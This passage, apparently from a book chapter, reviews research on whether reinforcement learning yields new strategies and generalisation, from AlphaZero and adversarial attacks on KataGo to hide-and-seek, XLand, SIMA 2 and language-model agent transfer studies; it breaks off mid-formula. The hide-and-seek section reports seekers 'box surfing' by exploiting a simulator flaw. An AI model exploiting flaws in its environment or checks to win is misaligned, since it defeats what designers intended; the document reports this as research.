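Larger training runs have produced clearer cases of new strategies than the run-up in Car-Ramp, and the best known come from board games. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, and its 37th move in the second game astonished professional commentators. AlphaGo learned first from records of human games and then by self-play, in which an agent plays against copies of itself. A later program, AlphaZero, started with only the rules. It went on to beat world-champion programs in chess, shogi and Go, according to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021).

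Some of what AlphaZero learned may still be new to people. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to extract chess concepts from its network, along with positions that illustrate them. Four top grandmasters improved at solving these positions. The sample is small, but players this strong would probably have gained little from ideas they already knew.

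Although these strategies were new to experts, AlphaZero had already used them in training games against itself. The matches were also close to its training, because it trained separately on each game and then played that game under the same rules.

### Positions that self-play rarely visits

A superhuman player can fail when only its opponent changes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and won more than 97 per cent of games against it at superhuman settings. The attacking programs win by luring KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well, and human experts can learn the method and use it without a computer's help. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training of the attacking programs.

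The way self-play chooses its training positions suggests an explanation for both the original moves and the blunders, though this is an inference rather than an experimental result. Let $d_{\pi,\nu}(s)$ be how often position $s$ arises when policy $\pi$ plays opponent $\nu$, and let $e(s)$ be the size of the mistake $\pi$ makes there. Self-play mainly reduces the first of these sums, while an attacker looks for an opponent $\nu$ that makes the second one large:

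$$\sum_s d_{\pi,\pi}(s)\,e(s) \qquad\qquad \sum_s d_{\pi,\nu}(s)\,e(s)$$

As both copies improve, the program gets a great deal of practice in positions that human masters never explored, but very little in positions that a strong player has no reason to create. A blunder that would occur once in a billion self-play games hardly affects the first sum, but an attacker may be able to cause it in almost every game.

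The original attack on KataGo involved a group of stones joined in a ring, and KataGo's developer responded by adding the attacker's positions to training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version, which had already trained on such attacks. The developer added positions from that attacker too. Another attacker, using a larger, oblong ring, then won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 steps of search per move. A different attack induced KataGo to give away two stones.

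The lower win rates suggest that the defences made attacks harder. However, KataGo still lost to a bigger ring after training on many rings, so lack of practice cannot fully explain the loss. It may have learned to handle particular shapes of ring without learning a rule that covers all of them.

### Hide-and-seek

New strategies are much easier to recognise in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) than in board games, where it takes an expert. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each step, the hiders earn 1 point if they are all out of sight and lose 1 if a seeker sees any of them; the seekers' rewards are the reverse. Agents can grab objects or lock them in place, but earn nothing directly for doing so. The seekers cannot move for the first 40 per cent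 of each episode.

At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building shelters from boxes and locking the boxes in place. Another 75 million episodes later, the seekers were using ramps to climb in. Within another 10 million, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there.

Baker and colleagues expected the sequence to end here. But after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers began to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter. This "box surfing" works because the simulator lets agents move themselves even when they are not touching the ground. The hiders responded by locking every box before building a shelter.

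These strategies meet most of the criteria for novelty relative to the start of training. They are easy to describe, nobody demonstrated them, and the agents used them repeatedly. Box surfing was also new to the designers. Competition created variety because each successful strategy changed the problem the other team had to solve. Variety in the environment also mattered. When Baker and colleagues randomised the layout and objects less, fewer of the six stages appeared.

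The agents developed these strategies during training. When Baker and colleagues gave them separate tests of skills such as navigation and construction, they learned faster or performed better in the end than agents starting from scratch on several tests, but the differences were not drastic. The researchers suspect that the agents' skills were too closely tied to hide-and-seek to be easily reused. Learning to build a shelter from boxes in one game is therefore weak evidence that an agent can build things in general.

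### A robot hand

A simulator always differs somewhat from the physical world, so a robot trained in simulation meets conditions outside its training distribution whenever it is used in the real world. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) addresses this with automatic domain randomisation, which starts with a single simulated environment and widens the range of conditions as the policy improves.

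The clearest comparison uses a simpler task than the cube, in which the hand turns a block to a series of target positions. A trial ends when the hand drops the block, runs out of time or succeeds 50 times in a row. The figures are the average number of consecutive successes over 500 simulated trials and 10 real ones.

| Training conditions | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
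| Automatic, small range | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium range | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large range | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, largest range, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first and fourth policies trained for the same time and differed only in their training conditions. They scored about the same in simulation, but the one trained on a wider range of conditions did about five times as well on the real hand. The spread of training conditions also made a large difference in the regression experiments. The other automatic policies also differ in how long they trained, so they are weaker evidence of the effect of range alone.

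The paper also reports signs of "emergent meta-learning", its name for in-context adaptation by policies with a memory. The block results alone can't establish this. A policy might do well on the real hand by working out how slippery the block is and adjusting, or by turning blocks in one careful way that works at any level of friction. In either case, the policy transferred an existing skill rather than a new strategy.

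### XLand: changing the game itself

In all of these runs the goal stayed the same from training to testing. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) introduced XLand, which changes the goal as well. An XLand task consists of a world, a game and the other players. The world is a three-dimensional landscape of floors and ramps containing cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Each player has either a gadget that freezes an object in place for five seconds or one that briefly removes an object or player.

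The game gives each player a goal built from simple relations: being near something, being on it, seeing it or holding it. Goals can combine these relations with "and", "or" and "not". For example, a player might have to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or else see an opponent. Hide-and-seek needs only one relation per player, since the seeker has to see the opponent and the hider has to avoid being seen. With about 200 basic relations available, there are more than $10^{37}$ possible two-player games. The agent sees the world from its own viewpoint and receives a description of its goal, but it does not observe its reward.

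Each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million tasks and 200 billion steps, according to DeepMind.

As with Kinetix levels, many random tasks were too easy or too hard to be useful. Before using a task, the system therefore ran ten episodes with the agent and ten with a player that acted at random. It accepted the task only if all three of these conditions held:

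- The agent seldom achieved a high score, so there was still something to learn.
- The agent usually beat the random player by a set margin, so the task was not hopeless.
- The random player did badly, so the task needed some skill.

The thresholds changed during training. Several agents trained side by side, and when one clearly outperformed another across the validation tasks, the system replaced the weaker agent's weights and thresholds with the stronger agent's, then slightly altered the thresholds. Removing the filter cut performance on the harder test tasks by about 65 per cent.

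Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents. Each later generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one, which also joined the pool of opponents. In the first two generations, an agent earned a point for achieving its goal, then for undoing it, then for achieving it again. This encouraged agents to move things around, whereas an agent with the ordinary reward risks losing points whenever it disturbs a scene. The last three generations used the ordinary reward.

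The final agent earned some reward in 95 per cent of the test tasks, and Stooke and colleagues found that the rest were impossible even for people. One successful step out of 900 is enough to earn some reward, so they also compared each score with the best that a mixture of their trained agents could achieve in the same game. The agent's median score was 112 per cent of that benchmark, and it scored at least 82 per cent on nine-tenths of the tasks.

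### Slabs, cubes and chasms

Researchers also tested the agent on 42 hand-written tasks held out of training, including capture the flag and hide-and-seek. Some of these tasks could not have arisen in training, because the program that built the training worlds always connected the floors with ramps.

In one of these worlds, the agent had to reach a purple pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp leading to it. It walked around looking, then began to throw objects around. After about five seconds, a slab landed with one end on the upper floor. The agent froze the slab in place, walked up it and reached the pyramid. DeepMind shows the same agent reaching the pyramid in several other ways, and says that such behaviour often looks accidental but occurs consistently.

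Another task required the agent to put a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one but not near each other. It pushed all three together, looked at the result, and kept rearranging them. At about 50 seconds it happened on an arrangement that satisfied the goal, and it stopped. Because it could not observe its reward, it must have recognised the solution from what it saw.

The agent never succeeded in tasks that needed several ramps. When a chasm separated it from its target, it fell in and could not get out; the training worlds had no inescapable places. In another task, it had to lead a player that was following it onto a particular floor, but it never experimented to see how the other player would respond. After 100 million steps of practice on this task, which took about half an hour of computing, it succeeded consistently. On most of the hand-written tasks chosen for extra practice,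 an agent trained from scratch earned no reward in the same time.

### AdA: learning the rules over several attempts

The XLand agent had one attempt at each task. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained an agent called AdA to improve over several attempts (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*). They added rules for combining objects. These rules are much like those in Banyan, but they change from task to task and may be hidden from the agent.

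Each training episode consisted of one to six trials of the same task, with each trial lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The agent kept its memory when the world reset after each trial. In the main single-player run, AdA trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion.

AdA's score rose with further trials on more than 80 per cent of 1,000 new tasks from the training distribution. On the first trial, AdA did no worse than an agent trained only on single trials. Bauer and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the system to see what the improvement depended on.

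An ordinary recurrent network, which compresses the past into a running summary, failed to adapt. Networks with access to stored experience adapted, and longer memories helped. An agent trained on at most 6 trials stopped improving after about 13, but one trained on up to 24 trials with a longer memory kept improving for more than half an hour.

Agents did much better when trained mainly on tasks at the edge of their ability than when trained on tasks drawn at random. The best method kept an archive of tasks on which the agent seemed to fall furthest short of the best possible performance.

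**Task variety.** Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks (50,000 worlds and 500,000 games) did better on new tasks than agents trained on 200 million (4,000 worlds and 50,000 games), and the advantage was greater for the larger network. Both pools came from the same generator, so this is evidence about increasing the number of tasks rather than adding new kinds of task.

Bauer and colleagues also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-written tasks. Both improved at a similar pace over repeated trials, although the people reported lag in the controls, which may have lowered their scores. People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not. One of these, Spacer Tool, requires using one object to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. People already know about pushing things with sticks from outside the game, while AdA could learn only from XLand.

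### How new the behaviour was

The held-out tasks in both projects had much in common with the training tasks. The XLand agent had never played hide-and-seek, but it had pursued the goal of seeing another player in games where that player had a different goal. The objects, gadgets, controls and physics were also familiar. Most of these tests therefore combined familiar parts in new ways. Succeeding at them is still an achievement, because the agent had to turn an unfamiliar goal into suitable actions without practice.

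The world without a ramp was a greater departure from training, because it was outside the support of the training distribution. The agent may still have learned its strategy during training, by climbing on slabs as a shortcut in worlds that did have ramps. Stooke and colleagues do not report searching the training episodes for this. They suggest that the agent might have thrown objects because it was looking for a hidden ramp, or because it had a general habit of disturbing its surroundings when it had no better option. The failure on tasks with several ramps fits the second explanation better. If random throwing produced a usable ramp in one attempt out of five, it would produce two in a row only once in 25, while an agent that understood how to build a ramp could repeat the procedure.

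The experiment with the cubes may have a similar explanation. The first two generations earned reward for repeatedly changing the state of the world, and later generations began by imitating them. Shuffling objects until the scene matches the goal could be a habit from that stage. It is a useful general heuristic, but the agent probably learned it in training rather than deriving it from the structure of the cube puzzle.

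Training rewarded AdA for improving over trials, so its ability to do so was not a new way of learning either. In a test, it discovers the content of a rule, such as which two objects combine, while the form of the rule stays the same. This resembles Ruthenis's routine with slots. The failure on Spacer Tool also fits the Bayesian account, in which an agent is slow to consider possibilities that rarely occurred in training.

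Bauer and colleagues let an expert agent control AdA's body for the first trial, while AdA only received the observations. AdA had never trained with demonstrations, but on the median hand-written task it then scored higher than it did without a demonstration. Its method of learning from its own experience also worked on experience that another agent produced. However, early tests suggested that human demonstrations could not overcome the limits of the tasks AdA had trained on.

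### SIMA 2: games made by other people

Commercial video games are a stronger test, since different studios design their physics, menus and objects. In *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's SIMA Team trained an agent on seven such games and three research environments. Unlike AdA, SIMA 2 started from a language model, Gemini Flash-Lite. It learned mainly from recordings of people playing, and then from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable outcomes. It sees only the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse.

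The team held ASKA and Minecraft out of this training. ASKA is a Viking survival game that first became available in June 2024. The Minecraft test used 50 types of task, such as mining coal or fighting zombies. SIMA 2 completed tasks of 26 types, while its predecessor, SIMA 1, completed tasks of only two. In each game, SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA 1's.

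People who had played video games, but never Minecraft or ASKA, succeeded in about 19 per cent of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32 per cent of a sample of the ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team concludes that the agent's initial performance is approaching that of a human newcomer, but warns against reading much into the comparison. These were the players' first attempts, under the same time limits as the agent, and people usually learn a game's basics within two or three tasks.

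It is also difficult to tell where SIMA 2's ability comes from. The agent had not trained on Minecraft, though Gemini's pretraining data presumably included a great deal about the game. But pretraining alone was not enough. Without the game training, Flash-Lite succeeded in only 3.2 per cent of tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0 per cent. It is plausible that the training games taught SIMA 2 how to move and use menus, while Gemini supplied knowledge of what a campfire or a zombie looks like. Separating the two contributions would require training agents from the same Gemini model on different numbers of games. The comparison with SIMA 1 does not do this because the two agents differ in many other ways.

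In a third game, The Gunk, the player uses a handheld device that sucks up slime, a feature absent from the training games. The agent read the words "absorb" and "hold" on the screen and worked out that it should hold down the mouse button. With a person giving it instructions, it got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of the game. The action and the game world were unfamiliar, but the agent had the on-screen hint and followed a person's plan. *SIMA 2* gives good evidence that skills carry over to games with different designers, but much less evidence of new strategies, since ASKA and Minecraft mostly require the gathering, building and fighting that the agent had already practised elsewhere.

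The SIMA Team also let the agent practise in ASKA without human demonstrations. In one version, the agent attempted a fixed set of tasks, a Gemini model scored recordings of the attempts from 0 to 100, and the agent trained on the scored attempts. Over successive rounds, its scores rose above 50, the threshold for success, on every task in the set. This shows that the agent can learn a new game without human players to copy, but because it had trained on ASKA, the result is not evidence that it could already play the game.

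## Language-model agents trained in a few environments and tested in others

SIMA 2 practised in seven commercial games before it was tested in new ones, but some developers think a general agent would need thousands of environments. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that reinforcement learning today is like language modelling before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. They say developers still train on narrow tasks, and the resulting skills deteriorate quickly outside them. Before GPT-3, the best results on a language task usually came from a model fine-tuned for it. GPT-3 could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt, and it often beat the fine-tuned models.

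*The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* hypothesises that training across thousands of diverse environments would produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. The essay is from Mechanize, which builds training environments and so has a commercial interest in the hypothesis.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues against the related idea that AI systems which master coding and AI research will soon master everything else. In his view, models become good at what they get to practise. He cites Mechanize's own description of an environment as a week's work by one engineer to correct one observed failure in a leading model, and infers that models improve one fix at a time. If reinforcement learning generalised well, he would expect AI companies to have shown it by now, though he allows that he may be underrating how well it generalises. He also doubts that developers can simulate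 the missing practice, because they would have to recognise success in tasks they do not yet understand, and success in a market depends on what customers want, which nobody can fully discover without selling to them.

Both sides accept that narrow training currently generalises poorly. They disagree about whether adding environments would improve generalisation or only teach the model to handle the added environments. An experimenter can test this by holding the amount of training fixed, increasing the variety of environments, and evaluating the model in environments unlike any it trained in.

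### What a change in score can mean

Suppose an agent trains on a puzzle, and its success rate in an online shop then rises from 30 to 35 per cent. It may have gained a skill that helps in both places, such as checking a plan before acting. Or it may only have learned to write its actions more reliably in the form the software accepts, which would raise its score even if it shopped no better than before.

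A drop in the score is also ambiguous, because the agent may have lost the ability to shop, or it may be writing puzzle moves where the shopping environment requires a search.

Comparing two trained agents can also mislead if the original model's score is left out. Suppose a model scores 38 per cent in a shopping environment, and two agents trained from it in other environments score 34 and 30 per cent there. Neither agent improved at shopping, and the first scores higher only because it lost less of the model's original ability.

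### Training in one environment and testing in three

Liu and colleagues at Meta studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, in four text environments: WebShop (an online shop), Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), ALFWorld (a household) and SciWorld (a laboratory). They tested the agent in-domain, on new tasks from the environment where it trained, and cross-domain, on the other three environments.

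The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so its scores there had little room to fall. Liu and colleagues therefore prepared two starting checkpoints (saved versions of the model). They trained the first with 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop. They fine-tuned the second on expert demonstrations in SciWorld and on the model's own attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop. Each main training run lasted 150 steps, with three random seeds, and the scores are averages over the last four checkpoints. The table gives success rates in per cent for runs that started from the second checkpoint.

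| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Every agent improved greatly in the environment where it trained but generally got worse in others. Of the six cross-domain scores that Liu and colleagues report from the first starting point, four fell, in one case from 34.4 to 15.0 per cent, and the other two rose by at most 1.5 points. The study is therefore mostly about keeping old skills, and Liu and colleagues describe their focus as prevention.

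Training in ALFWorld reduced the agents' success in SciWorld more than training in the shop or on the puzzle did, even though ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve finding and handling objects in rooms.

### Two properties, four environments

Liu and colleagues looked for properties of the training environments that might explain how much performance the agents kept. The first, state information richness, is how much the agent has to read at each step, measured by the average number of characters in an observation. The second, planning complexity, is how hard it is to put together a long sequence of actions. To estimate it, they had the second starting checkpoint make 128 attempts in each environment and averaged the number of steps, counting each failure as the maximum of 50.

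| Trained in | Characters per observation | Average steps | Starting score kept elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 91% |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 86% |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 74% |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 71% |

The last column is the sum of each agent's three cross-domain scores from the previous table, divided by the same sum before training. The two best environments have both long observations and long tasks, while WebShop has shorter tasks and ALFWorld has shorter observations.

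Four environments are very few for a claim about two properties. The rank correlation between average steps and the share kept is 0.6, but a random ordering of four items would give a correlation at least that high about one time in five. For characters the correlation is 0.4, which would be matched or exceeded by chance three times in eight. Some of the differences are also tiny. Liu and colleagues class ALFWorld's 42.0 steps as medium and SciWorld's 43.5 as high. If a success takes about ten steps, five extra failures in 128 attempts would account for that 1.5-step gap.

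The order better fits a simpler explanation, which is that agents that learned more in training forgot more elsewhere. The ALFWorld agent gained 61 points in its training environment and kept the smallest share of its performance in other environments, while the SciWorld agent gained 20 points and kept the largest. Across all four agents, the rank correlation between the gain and the share kept is -0.8.

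To test this explanation, Liu and colleagues trained for longer in the two best environments. After 300 steps, the Sokoban agent had gained more than 60 points in Sokoban and kept 82 per cent of its starting score in the other environments. After 240 steps, the SciWorld agent had gained about 41 points in SciWorld and kept 84 per cent. The amount learned therefore doesn't fully explain the results. However, one headline result did not survive the longer training. At 150 steps, the Sokoban agent scored 13.0 per cent in SciWorld, compared with 10.0 for the ALFWorld agent, but at 300 steps it scored only 9.7.

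Liu and colleagues call the correlations "indicative rather than conclusive", and they followed up with an intervention. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant text, such as a remark that the wall is blue, to the agent's observations, without changing the task, the available actions or the rewards. Of the 15 cross-domain scores, 11 rose, three fell and one did not change, and the average rose from 16.4 to 19.2 per cent.

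This is better evidence than the correlations, since only the observations changed. But adding irrelevant text differs somewhat from choosing an environment with more to read. A Sokoban observation is long because it lists the position of every wall and box, and the agent needs much of that information. The added text may instead help by teaching the agent to ignore distractions. Some added text would also weaken the test. Liu and colleagues suggest putting a monitor in the household that displays a random WebShop page, which would expose an agent to WebShop before it is tested there.

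In 14 of the 15 cases, the agent still did worse than before training. The exception was the agent trained in WebShop with added text, which succeeded in 25.8 per cent of ALFWorld tasks, up from 21.9 per cent before training.

### Practice beforehand and thinking aloud

The fine-tuning that produced the second checkpoint resembles mid-training, an extra training stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. It protected the skills it covered. When the agent then trained in Sokoban, its WebShop score fell from 38.3 to 34.0 per cent, compared with a fall from 34.4 to 15.0 per cent without the fine-tuning. The WebShop and ALFWorld examples were the model's own attempts and weren't filtered for success, so it can't have learned much from them about how to succeed. Training on them seems to have made its existing abilities harder to overwrite.

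Sokoban was not in the fine-tuning data, and the effect there was the reverse. Training in WebShop raised the agent's Sokoban score slightly, from 12.5 to 12.8 per cent, when it started from the first checkpoint, but lowered it from 14.1 to 9.0 per cent when it started from the second. Training in ALFWorld gave the same pattern. Sokoban was the only environment in the study that the fine-tuning data left out, so other skills missing from the data might not decline in the same way.

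Liu and colleagues also trained and tested agents that had to act immediately, without writing out their reasoning first. The agents that reasoned step by step did better in 13 of the 17 cross-domain comparisons they report. Three of the four exceptions were tests in Sokoban. Reasoning sometimes hurt in-domain. From the second checkpoint, the Sokoban agent gained 61 points without reasoning and 36 with it.

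In the most extreme case, an agent trained in ALFWorld without reasoning succeeded in 1.0 per cent of WebShop tasks, compared with 30.5 per cent for the agent that reasoned. Liu and colleagues suggest that responding immediately encourages brittle habits suited to one environment. The near-zero score could also mean that the agent no longer wrote valid WebShop actions. Training penalised invalid actions by 0.1, against a reward of 10 for success, so it taught format as well as strategy. Counting invalid actions in the test would help to show whether the agent failed because of poor strategy or incorrect formatting.

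### The same budget, spread more widely

Every agent in that study trained in a single environment, so the results can't show what happens as the number grows. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, compared one training environment with four. They had already found that increasing the number of real coding problems from 25,000 to 81,000 brought little benefit. They then gave one copy of the model Qwen3-8B 20,000 problems from one environment, and another copy 5,000 problems from each of four:

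- In induction, the model writes a program that turns given inputs into given outputs.
- In abduction, it finds an input that would make a given program produce a given output.
- In deduction, it works out what a program will output.
- In fuzzing, it finds a valid input that makes a program fail a test.

One copy of the model was trained only on induction problems, and another on all four kinds. On new coding problems, the mixed copy had a slightly lower pass@1 than the induction-only copy but a higher pass@10. It also did better on two sets of mathematics problems, although neither copy was trained on mathematics at this stage. Unlike the mixed copy, the induction-only copy overfitted to easy coding problems, which hurt its performance on medium ones.

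This test fairly shows that spreading a fixed budget across environments can help, but it does not show that the number of environments was responsible. Deduction requires following a calculation step by step, which is closer to school mathematics than writing a program is, so a model trained on 20,000 deduction problems might have done just as well. Separating the effect of the number of environments from the effect of their type would require training on each of the other three environments alone.

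### Three tasks or ten

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Forge*, tested a wider range of numbers. Their tasks are ten optimisation problems, such as packing a knapsack, scheduling meetings and planning the shortest tour of a set of cities. A valid answer earns more reward the closer it comes to a solution from a standard algorithm:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + \begin{cases} q & \text{if the answer is valid} \\ -1.5 & \text{if it breaks a rule} \end{cases}$$

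Here $q$ is the quality of the answer, between 0 and 1, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is +1 if the response has the required structure and −1 otherwise. Li and colleagues trained a model with about 7 billion parameters and tested it on five benchmarks of logic, mathematics, scientific knowledge and instruction-following. Its average score was 50.4 before training, 53.0 after training on three tasks, 52.9 on five, 53.1 on seven and 53.6 on all ten. They conclude that task diversity drives generalisation more than data quantity does.

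The 0.6-point gap between three tasks and ten is probably within the noise. Li and colleagues report one score per setting, with no error bars. One of the five benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, has only 198 questions, so six more wrong answers there would have erased the difference. When the model trained only on the shortest-tour problem, changing the mix and order of easy and hard examples moved the average between 51.5 and 52.9, a range of 1.4 points.

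The highest score in that range equals the score for five tasks, so training on a single task can produce 2.5 of the 3.2 points gained by training on ten. That score is slightly inflated because it is the best of six runs. Training only on mathematics problems gave 53.9, higher than training on all ten optimisation tasks, although two of the five benchmarks test mathematics.

The pattern of gains suggests that much of the improvement was in format. The largest gain, from 73.5 to 79.6, was on an instruction-following benchmark that checks whether responses obey explicit requirements. Mathematics training raised the same score to 80.5. Both kinds of training reward a model for giving its answer in a form that a program can check, so both may teach it to follow formatting instructions. The knowledge score also rose by 4.1 points with ten tasks, but this is a difference of only eight questions.

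Li and colleagues found a much larger difference between reinforcement learning and imitation. Fine-tuning the same model on 10,000 good solutions from a stronger model lowered its average on the five benchmarks from 50.4 to 38.4. They attribute this to a lack of exploration, because a model that only copies solutions never learns from its own failed attempts. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, was also 25 times higher in fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning, and larger updates could overwrite more of what the model knew.

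### When environments interfere

In a larger test, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, collected 200 environments that present tasks as images and trained agents on increasing numbers of them while keeping total compute fixed. Performance rose and fell as the number of environments grew, rather than improving steadily.

They suspected that some environments were redundant and that others interfered with each other. Training on environment $e$ pushes the weights in some direction $g_e$, called the gradient. If two gradients point in opposite directions, learning one environment partly undoes the other. Zhu and colleagues therefore chose environments one at a time, giving each candidate a score based on those already in the set $S$:

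$$\text{Gain}(e \mid S) = \lambda_1\,\text{NewCoverage} - \lambda_2\,\text{Redundancy} - \lambda_3\,\text{Conflict}$$

The $\lambda$ values weight the terms. New coverage counts the abilities that a candidate exercises and the set does not yet, such as identifying the position of a target. To list these abilities, the researchers had a language model break recorded attempts into small meaningful steps. Redundancy is the candidate's similarity to the closest environment in the set, and conflict is how strongly its gradient opposes that of any environment in the set. The process stopped at 30 environments, which covered all 72 core abilities.

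The table gives results in held-out environments for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The first number in each pair is the success rate on tasks that take one response, and the second is a normalised score on tasks that take several.

| Training set | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 / 9.5 | 16.3 / 11.2 |
| All 200 | 17.6 / 8.3 | 19.6 / 12.5 |
| 30 random, balanced by category | 17.9 / 7.1 | 20.8 / 9.5 |
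| 30 selected | 21.0 / 12.2 | 23.2 / 17.0 |

Unlike most of the agents in Meta's study, the agents trained on selected environments outperformed the original model in environments they had never seen. Variety alone doesn't explain their advantage. When Zhu and colleagues removed the conflict term, the method chose 34 environments that still covered the abilities, but the smaller model's scores fell to 18.5 and 6.8, about the same as for a random set.

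The amount of interference also depends on whether the agent receives text or images. Zhu and colleagues made text versions of one set of environments, keeping the rules the same. A single model trained on all the environments did 1.3 per cent worse than separate models for each environment when given text, and 10.7 per cent worse when given images. Results from image-based agents may therefore overstate the interference in agents that read text.

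With a fixed training budget, an agent also gets less practice in each of 200 environments than in each of 30, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not have had enough in some of them. The full set might do better with more training. But a developer with a limited budget can still get better results from a small, well-chosen set than from a much larger one.

*RLVE* (2025) gives more encouraging evidence for adding environments. It describes several hundred text environments that generate reasoning problems, check the answers automatically, and raise the difficulty as the model improves. Models trained on larger collections did better on reasoning problems from environments outside the training set, as the environment-scaling hypothesis predicts. However, the tests were still problems with a single checkable answer, which are very different from the work of running an office.

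### From games to mathematics

Transfer from games to mathematics is a more demanding test, because the two have little in common on the surface. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains a language model through self-play on simple competitive games, including a small version of poker. *Play to Generalize* (2025) trains a vision-language model on arcade-style games such as Snake. Both models improved on mathematics benchmarks, although this training included no mathematics problems.

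The games may improve mathematics scores by teaching habits of reasoning, such as working through cases or estimating the chance of each outcome. But these models had already seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining, so the games may only have made them use it more reliably or write longer, better-organised answers. A useful control would reward the model for format and careful reasoning in a task with no strategy to learn. If mathematics scores rose as much as they did after the games, the games' strategic content would not be the cause.

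### One detailed workplace

The strongest result for training in a single environment comes from *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a retailer of computer parts with more than 2,500 records of customers, orders, products and policies. The agent answers customer-support requests using 23 software tools. Experts wrote a checklist for each task, and a language model grades the agent's final response against it. The reward is the proportion of checklist items the response satisfies.

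Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, once through 1,000 tasks. Its success rate on 150 held-out tasks rose from 25.4 to 36.8 per cent. It also improved on four outside benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL Simple (one tool call) | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| BFCL Parallel (several calls at once) | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-Bench Retail (customer service) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
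| Toolathlon (long tasks in 32 programs) | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The first two benchmarks mainly test whether the model calls tools correctly, which partly depends on format, and the third is close to the training domain. Toolathlon provides the best evidence of a broader skill because its 108 tasks include grading coursework and managing servers. The standard deviation over three runs was 2.2 points before training and 0.6 after, so the 6.8-point gain is unlikely to come from variation between runs.

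These results contrast sharply with the losses in Meta's study, but the experiments differ in many ways. GLM 4.6 is far larger than Llama-3.1-8B and was already competent with tools. All four outside benchmarks also involve calling tools, whereas an agent moving from Sokoban to WebShop must use a different set of actions. Mehta and colleagues did not test for losses in unrelated abilities such as mathematics.

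Mehta and colleagues, who work for Surge AI, the company that makes the environment, attribute the transfer to the environment's quality, diversity and realism. They did not train the model in a simpler or less realistic version for comparison, so a plain simulation with the same tools might have produced the same gains. They list such comparisons as future work.

Persistence is one habit that could have carried over. Agents in Corecraft often fail by asking for a list of orders, receiving ten, and treating the list as complete, when ten is the most the tool will return. Learning to check for more would help an agent in almost any program. After training, GLM 4.6 took an average of 33.2 turns on a Toolathlon task, up from 27.9. It also became more consistent. The share of tasks it solved in all three runs rose from 9.3 to 17.6 per cent, while the share it solved in at least one rose from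 29.6 to 35.2 per cent.

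## Whether reinforcement learning adds strategies to a language model

Training in Corecraft raised the share of Toolathlon tasks that GLM 4.6 solved in at least one of three runs, but three runs are too few to tell whether the model had learned to do anything new. It might have solved the extra tasks before training too if it had been given a hundred attempts.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning only increases the frequency of solutions that a language model could already produce, which they call sharpening, or also enables the model to produce solutions that it couldn't before. If it only sharpens, training an agent in more environments will make it more reliable but will not give it new strategies.

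A language model gives almost every string of text some tiny probability, so in practice, saying that a model "could not produce" a solution means that the solution was so rare that nobody would have found it by sampling.

### Measuring with pass@k

If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

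Two models that almost always fail on the first attempt can have very different pass@256 scores. A model with a 1 per cent success rate has a pass@256 of about 92 per cent, while a model that succeeds once in a million attempts has a pass@256 of about 0.03 per cent.

Researchers do not know $p$, so they draw $n$ samples, where $n$ is at least $k$, and count the number $c$ that are correct. The usual estimate for one problem is

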